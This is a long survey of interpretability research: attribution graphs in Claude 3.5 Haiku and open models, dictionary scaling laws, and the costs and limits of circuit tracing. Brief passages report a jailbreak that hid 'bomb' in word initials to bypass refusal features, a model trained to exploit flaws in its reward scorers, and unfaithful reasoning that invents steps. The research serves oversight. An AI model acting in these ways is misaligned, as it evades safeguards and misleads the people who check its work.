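Features have an advantage over heads here because researchers can label what each feature responds to. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model and has not published its parameter count. The study's cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features.

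One of their cases is the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Hanna and colleagues later repeated on Gemma 2. The model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a memorised link between the two cities. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, and both sets activated features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

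Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", as it later did in Gemma 2. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activations. Each intervention disturbed one path and left the other mostly intact, which is strong evidence for two separate steps. The experiments do not establish how much the direct route contributes when the model runs without intervention.

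The second case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". This happened before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

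These features also influenced the words leading up to the end of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model choose wording that suited "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a lone white rabbit".

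This is the most convincing case because the interventions changed whole lines in sensible ways. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned, and we can't tell which from the graphs.

The other cases in the paper are more briefly told:

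- **Opposites in three languages.** In English, French and Chinese, the same features represented "opposite" and "small", and separate features tracked the language. Features overlapped more between languages than in a smaller model.
- **Addition.** For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another found its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one.
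- **Diagnosis.** A list of symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and these led the model to suggest asking about the patient's vision.
- **Invented facts.** The model credited a well-known researcher with a paper he did not write. Features for familiar names had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features.
- **Refusals.** Features for particular dangers fed into general "harmful request" features. In a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, the model spelled the word out letter by letter without activating the features that would have led it to refuse.
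- **Unfaithful reasoning.** Asked for a cosine it could not calculate and given a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate step.
- **A hidden goal.** Researchers had trained one model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 of the chats they tested.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs, each of which explains one token, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, with validation taking longer. They don't report how long they spent on the failures. If failures took as long as successes, each useful graph required four to eight hours of skilled work before validation.

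### Withheld answers, line breaks and pictures

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that answer multiple-choice questions by selecting options marked by "correct answer" features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment that used these heads to study why the model sometimes gives wrong answers to people who state a harmful purpose. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

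They considered three explanations:

1. *The harmful context makes the model misjudge which answer is correct.* This was mostly wrong. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option for 93% of the questions.
2. *The heads select the correct answer and a later component reverses it.* This was wrong too, because the heads themselves often attended to the incorrect option.
3. *Refusal features interfere with the heads.* The evidence supported this one. A "refuse and redirect" feature at the position reading the options combined with "harm detection" features on the options to lower the attention scores. In a typical head, this pair's interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs.

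Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only where it enters the attention scores of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is much stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than a general change in behaviour would be. The evidence for the other half of the account is weaker, because suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, although boosting it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic's researchers suggest that many features may jointly detect harm, and they found unexplained error components interacting with the refusal feature. They describe the work as preliminary.

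Some mechanisms don't divide neatly into features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model must start a new line when the next word will not fit, but its input is tokens, which don't directly show their length in characters. The paper found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the line. As the count rises, the activation vector moves along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Each feature in the dictionary covers one stretch of the curve, much as a "place cell" in an animal's brain fires when the animal is in a certain spot. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left.

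The researchers confirmed the account with interventions and also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the count. These illusions are a new failure that follows from the proposed mechanism, so they are better evidence for it than another successful ablation would be. The result also shows a drawback of dictionaries, because an attribution graph shows the single curve as many separate features, which makes the mechanism look more complicated than it is.

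In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same geometry in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using four other quantities: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the tokens themselves, but not when it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning. How strongly the curves twisted also depended on the model's architecture. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break task on open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model does it.

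*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution graphs to the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which takes images as well as text. An image encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

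In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars or of Earth. Suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed the later features and the output to match Earth. In another graph, the picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, which the text didn't mention. They also examined a picture of a hand with six fingers, which the model miscounts. Their graph suggests that strong "hand" features activate features for "five" and outweigh the visual features for "six".

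These results are harder to trust than the ones from Claude. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so it is unknown whether the original would respond the same way. They also judged the effects by inspection and did not measure them over many pictures. Analysing images also takes more labour. Computing a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one processor, but finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 hours of processor time. People then had to group the features by hand. Many of the visual features were near-duplicates, and for picture arithmetic, the researchers could not easily tell the features that do a calculation from those that hold its result.

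### One behaviour in models of several sizes

The cases so far differ in model, behaviour and method, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of model size. To do that, they have to follow one behaviour through a family of models.

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. The four tasks were simple and included indirect object identification and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. They used an automated method to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

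Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head that helped continue number sequences lost that role just as another head gained it. Performance hardly changed, because other heads compensated.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survived these changes. For each step of the name-finding circuit, they divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced that step. A ratio of 100% would mean that the proposed heads account for the entire effect. The ratios stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed and were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the final step, they were above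 70%.

Here the algorithm stayed the same in outline while the components changed, though some details varied. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger ones did, and the heads that suppress repeated names helped Pythia but had hurt GPT-2 Small. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Consistency was more likely in this study because the models shared their training data and the tasks were easy enough for nearly all of them. Tigges and colleagues think the pattern may well differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

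*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found similar components in unrelated model families. A successor head turns an item into the next in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". The paper counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the right successor over the other items in the sequence for more than half of the tokens in eight sets, including numbers, days, months and letters. Such heads appeared in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

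Gould and colleagues then analyzed the strongest successor head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its input contains features for the last digit of an item's place in its sequence, so that "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share one. A simple classifier trained only on numerals to read the last digit was also right for 94 of 102 items from the other sets, which is good evidence of a shared code for order. However, when the researchers separated the numerical part of a token's representation and combined it with another sequence, the head did not always produce the right successor, so they had not isolated exactly what it uses. They also searched for heads that pass a particular test, so finding them in many models shows that this component recurs, but not that the rest of each circuit is the same.

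Later studies repeated this kind of comparison with features and extended it to larger open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described it as the largest study of feature circuits in open models to date. Chinchilla is five times as large as the biggest of these models, but its circuit consisted of whole heads and MLP layers rather than features. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the scarcity of larger studies to a lack of open transcoders for large models. Their own experiments needed only about a day on one H200 processor.

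One test of planning used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its graphs contained "accountant" features that activated features for saying "an", and setting the planning features to zero made it worse at these cases. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed. Multiplying the activations of these features by five greatly improved the models' answers. The mechanism therefore seems to exist in an incomplete form in models that are too small to do the task reliably.

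On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models gave a different result from Claude. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes the model to produce a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to choose words that lead up to it. In the larger Qwen models, features for a rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. Towards the end of the second line, the model retrieved the sound by attending to that position. When these features were replaced with those for another sound, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning.

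To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the new lines and tested whether these led up to the new rhyme better than the original lines did. With the steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the new lines were no better. Only a few features prepared short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could lead to "in the night".

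The two studies found different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a word before starting the line, while Qwen kept track of a sound and chose a word to match it at the end. Size may be the reason, and the trend within the Qwen family supports this. But the models also had different training, and the researchers used different kinds of transcoder. By contrast, the Dallas example looked much the same in Claude as in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Whether two models use the same algorithm probably depends on how many good ways there are to do the task.

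*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a more practical behaviour, remembering facts between conversations, in four Qwen-3 models. Using a program called mem0, the model extracts facts from a conversation ("write"), decides whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts ("manage"), and later uses them to answer questions ("read"). For each job, the researchers set the circuit's ten most important features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's original output changed. They then subtracted the change caused by zeroing random active features in the same layers, so a score near 0 means that the circuit mattered no more than the random features.

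| Model size (parameters) | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that circuits for managing memories appear before circuits for their content, and they found the same order in two Gemma 3 models. But the smallest Qwen model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so it must have some way of reading its memory. The method traces only the path through the MLP layers and holds attention fixed, so it could miss a mechanism that relies mainly on attention. The order also depends on the prompt. With another memory program, A-MEM, the writing circuit was detectable in the smallest model too.

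The scores fall in models larger than 4 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues attribute this to larger models distributing the computation over more features. When they zeroed 100 features instead of ten, the writing score rose from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model but barely changed in the 4-billion-parameter one. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully account for the fall, since 0.358 is still only about half the smaller model's score. A short list of features may explain a small model well but a larger one poorly, even if both perform the task in a similar way.

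### How the choice of cases limits the conclusions

Nearly all of these researchers selected their material before tracing. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did especially well. Hanna and Ameisen traced only couplets that rhymed, and Mao and colleagues traced only correct outputs. These choices make sense for finding out how an ability works, but they leave out the errors an inspector would most want explained. Lindsey and colleagues also selected after tracing, by publishing cases in which the graph revealed something. They call these cases existence proofs and say the sample is undoubtedly biased.

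One well-tested couplet is enough to refute the view that language models never look beyond the next word, but it can't show how often they do. The success rate of one in four doesn't apply to ordinary use, because it covers only prompts that the researchers chose, which tended to be short and have a clear answer. Long, ambiguous or badly written prompts might have a lower rate. To estimate the rate for ordinary use, researchers would have to draw prompts at random from real use and decide in advance what counts as an explanation.

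The low rate matters most when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time, and that tracing never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues say much the same without numbers: if their present methods found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

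## Measurements of how interpretability changes with size and compute

Circuit tracing gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Larger dictionaries might raise that share. Developers of language models can often predict a large model's loss with a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size and training compute and is fitted to a series of small models. Interpretability researchers have found similar laws for how closely a dictionary reproduces a model's activations. It is less clear whether the features of larger dictionaries are also easier to understand, and there seems to be no published law for how much of a model's behaviour people can explain with a given amount of resources.

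### How closely dictionaries reproduce activations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of OpenAI models up to GPT-4. Their autoencoders keep the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, so the researchers can choose the sparsity directly. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction and divided it by the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is therefore perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than the guess. For a GPT-4 dictionary with $n$ features, trained until it stops improving, they fitted

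$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 32 active features per token, this becomes

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the irreducible error, which would remain even with an infinitely large dictionary. Gao and colleagues had not been sure this error would exist, but including it made the formula fit their results much better. They suggest it could arise because activations contain something other than sparse features, such as noise.

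The formula gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary with a million features and 0.30 for one with 17 million, about the size of the paper's largest. Another sixteenfold increase, to 268 million features, would lower the error only to 0.26, if the formula holds at that size. The number of training tokens a GPT-4 dictionary needs grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, and the compute per token grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so each sixteenfold increase in features takes about 100 times as much compute.

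Allowing more active features per token reduces the error with less compute than enlarging the dictionary. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an error of 0.23 for the 17-million-feature dictionary, which is lower than the error for a 268-million-feature dictionary with 32. But people then have to read four times as many features for every token.

Larger models are also harder to fit, which is a bad sign for scaling. With $k$ held at 32, Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding features reduced the error more slowly.

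A dictionary's nominal size can also be misleading, because some of its features may be dead, meaning they never activate. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in one of Anthropic's dictionaries were still in use after training. They changed the training method to prevent this, and only 7% of the features in their own largest dictionary were dead.

Other studies have found broadly similar curves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, reports that the best numbers of features and training steps both grow roughly as powers of the compute budget. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied dictionaries to embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and found that the error fell as $n^{-0.12}$ to $n^{-0.18}$, where $n$ is the number of features. At the middle of that range, halving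 the error takes about 100 times as many features.

The newest of these laws covers training data as well as size. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fitted it to 96 sparse autoencoders for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. If $D$ is the number of features and $N$ is the effective amount of training data, which counts repeated data for less than fresh data, then the share of the variance explained is

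$$EV(D,N) = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the two subtracted terms are the penalties for too few features and too little data. At the largest training budget, dictionaries with 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 features explained 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% of the variance, so each doubling added less than the one before. The fitted ceiling $E_\infty$ is 76%, which would leave 24% unexplained however large the dictionary became. This is close to the 20% for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. Both figures are extrapolations, and the one for Llama comes from fairly small dictionaries.

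Koriagin and colleagues also trained 32,000-feature dictionaries on three Qwen-3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with the GPT-4 results, though the comparison covers just one layer of each model.

All of these laws concern dictionaries for a single layer or for text embeddings. For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which attribution graphs use, the best evidence is a comparison of the largest ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their two models:

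| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens for the CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as the smaller model's and used more of them on each token, but its error was still nearly twice as large. This suggests that CLTs fit larger models less well, but two models are too few to show whether the error would keep rising in a still larger model or level off.

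The two models also differ in more than size. The 18-layer model had gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training, whereas Haiku's CLT was also trained on the kind of text used in later stages. Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs on Haiku but kept it constant for the smaller model. Within each model, larger CLTs had lower errors. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would need CLTs of the same design for every model in a family such as Pythia or Qwen.

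### What can get worse as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary can have lower error but also more feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one general feature. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, twelve "during" prompts had no active feature in common.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, so the general feature doesn't activate on them. For example, a feature that seems to represent American cities might activate on all of them except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have their own features. Anyone who used the general feature to detect mentions of American cities would miss the most common cases.

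When Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 features on more varied data, reconstruction improved but absorption tended to increase. Larger CLTs were also somewhat less faithful to the original model.

A growing dictionary might also spend most of its new capacity on things it has already found. Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary, for example, divides the single curve for the character count among many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what would happen if this were common. They treat training as a way of dividing $N$ dictionary entries among the features that the model really has. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ entries, the total loss is

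$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is present. A feature that is simply on or off needs only one entry. If every feature were like this, the dictionary would learn them in order of frequency, and a dictionary with twice as many entries would find twice as many features. A curve is different because each extra entry can cover a shorter stretch of it a little more accurately. If the curve is in constant use, this small gain may reduce the loss more than finding a new but rare feature would.

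To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found keeps pace with the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number found is

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common curve filled most of the dictionary, and 100 million entries found only 3 million features. The loss still fell smoothly as a power of $N$, so this shortfall would not show up in a scaling law for reconstruction.

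It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave this way, because the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on artificial shapes and found that, for some hollow spheres, a dictionary could keep improving as thousands of entries were added. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, much as real features vary in strength, the gains stopped after about two entries per dimension. They consider this case more realistic. Heavy use of entries on curves should also produce many near-duplicates, but they found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2. The character count in Haiku therefore shows that dictionaries divide up curves, but not that this uses much of their capacity.

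### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". If it consisted only of features that the dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

Engels and colleagues first looked for a pattern in the errors. For each dictionary, they fitted one matrix to predict the error vector from the original activation. The matrix typically predicted about half of the variance in the error, and as much as 72% for some dictionaries. Random errors would not be predictable, so this suggests that dictionaries mostly fail to learn whole groups of directions. They call the part of the error that the matrix does not predict the nonlinear error.

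In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active features held fixed. Only the predictable part of the error shrank. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and had features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error is therefore unlikely to consist mainly of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find. Leaving it out also worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

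They then compared errors token by token and found that large dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. This is a concern for inspection because when error nodes hide the source of a refusal, as they did for the malware request with scrambled spelling, a larger dictionary of the same kind may well have high error on the same words.

A different kind of dictionary might leave less error. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error slightly by searching harder for the best combination of active features, and reduced it more when they also used the outputs of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model. At least some of the nonlinear error must therefore be structure that one dictionary at one layer cannot express. The "irreducible" error in the scaling laws is a limit only for the type of dictionary that the researchers fitted.

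### Whether the parts become easier to understand

A dictionary with low error could still have incomprehensible features, so researchers also try to measure how understandable the features are. Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to score the features in two ways. Both scores improved as their CLTs grew, and CLT features scored better than per-layer transcoder features, which scored better than neurons. The larger CLTs were also trained for longer, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

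Such scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" got a high score on an earlier automated test, even though the feature is inactive on most uses of the word. Explanations earned credit on that test for covering the cases where a feature is active, but lost too little for covering other cases. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific. Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A rising score is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with the score of a nearly random dictionary.

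In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had people judge the interpretability of nine image models. The models had 7 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. One reason to expect larger models to be more interpretable was that they have room to give more concepts their own unit, so they might rely less on superposition.

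Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers. When the examples were natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was clearly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The 80% figure overstates how well participants understood the units, because the new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole collection. Accuracy fell sharply with less extreme images.

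This is good evidence that the units of vision models had not become easier to interpret as the models improved. But the models differed in design as well as size, and all of them were tiny compared with current language models. The study also tested only the models' own units, which superposition makes hard to interpret, so it does not show whether dictionary features improve with scale.

### Training models to be easier to understand

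The results look better when researchers change how they train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

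To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string in a program with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other component fixed at its average activation. They considered a model more interpretable if these circuits had fewer connections. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

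The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that this happens, and found that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This successful prediction is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, like the visual illusions in Haiku's line-breaking.

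Gao and colleagues found that when the total number of weights was fixed, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but a worse language model. Increasing the model's size eased this tradeoff. With the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model was both more capable and more interpretable. Its connections were spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer.

This is the clearest case in which a larger model is easier to understand, but it covers only small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still reported in November 2026. Sparse training is also very inefficient, and the OpenAI researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with components that translate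 between the two models' activations, so that people can study the more readable sparse model in place of the dense one. They describe these results as preliminary, and the sparse model, like a CLT, may not be faithful to the model it replaces.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

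A second approach has been applied to larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built by Guide Labs. Just before the model chooses its output, a module expresses the model's internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. To train this module, the researchers built a library of over 33,000 concepts and software that labels text with them.

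They trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but this penalty did not grow with scale. All of their measures of interpretability improved with scale. For example, larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

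These scaling laws apply to a kind of interpretability, but not to circuits. The module shows which concepts contributed to an output, but not how the ordinary transformer underneath computes those concepts. The measures are also the company's own, and a high score does not guarantee that people could use the concepts to predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

### How much behaviour the dictionaries preserve, and at what cost

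One way to measure how reconstruction error affects behaviour is to run the model on the dictionary's reconstructions. When Gao and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature dictionary, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By another common measure, the same dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. The 10% figure gives a better idea of how much is missing, because the other measure compares the damage with the effect of setting the layer's entire residual stream to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor dictionary scores well.

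Preserving a model's behaviour is also harder when a dictionary replaces a step of computation. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, reports that transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model damaged its predictions more than sparse autoencoders trained on the same MLP outputs did. It suggests that transcoders might scale less well to larger models, but also lists other possible explanations, including mistakes in the code.

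CLTs become expensive quickly because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with $\ell$ layers, each $d$ dimensions wide, a CLT with $F$ features per layer has roughly

$$F d \left(\ell + \frac{\ell(\ell+1)}{2}\right)$$

parameters. The first term in the brackets is for reading from the residual stream and the second is for writing to the MLP outputs. Doubling the number of layers therefore makes a CLT nearly four times as large, even if the number of features per layer stays the same.

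In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of width 2,048. With 65,536 features per layer, the formula gives about 20 billion parameters for the CLT, compared with about 1 billion for the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They compressed the model's activations for 300 million tokens of text from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Their CLTs explained 70% to 80% of the variance.

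Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for the larger of two Gemma 2 models would take 18 times as long to train as one for the smaller. The larger CLT would have 2.5 times as many features and be trained on three times as much text, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the larger model's width and depth. These estimates assume that the number of features should grow with the model, but nobody has established how many a larger model needs.

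The largest published figures are for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it and trained over 1 trillion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the collection includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These models total about 44 billion parameters, so the dictionaries have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models they describe. Studying one behaviour would require only a small part of the collection, but these figures give an idea of what full coverage takes.

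Koriagin and colleagues found that once a dictionary had been trained on a sufficiently varied set of activations, repeating that set worked almost as well as collecting new ones. This reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss in reconstruction. But a dictionary can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ on each token, independently of the others, then a set of $U$ tokens has a $(1-p)^U$ chance of missing it. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, that chance is 67% with a set of 40 million tokens and 0.2% with a set of 640 million. Missing such a rare feature hardly changes the average error, so the dictionary would look just as good without it. However, an inspector may care most about rare features, such as one that is active only when a model is planning to deceive someone.

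These figures all exclude the time people spend working out what the features and circuits do. Even in the weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied in detail, and they had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple.

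## Theoretical limits on finding and identifying circuits

Some obstacles to circuit analysis are mathematical and might remain even if laboratories pay for bigger dictionaries and more skilled labour. The best circuit for a behaviour may take too long to find, and many other circuits may fit the model equally well. Without some assumption about how models represent concepts, researchers can provably match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

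### The cost of searching

The argument from search cost has three premises:

1. A circuit is a subset of a model's components. A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, because each component is either in or out.
2. Even in a small model, this is far too many subsets to test one by one.
3. No shortcut reliably finds the best subset.

If all of these hold, nobody can count on finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour in a large model.

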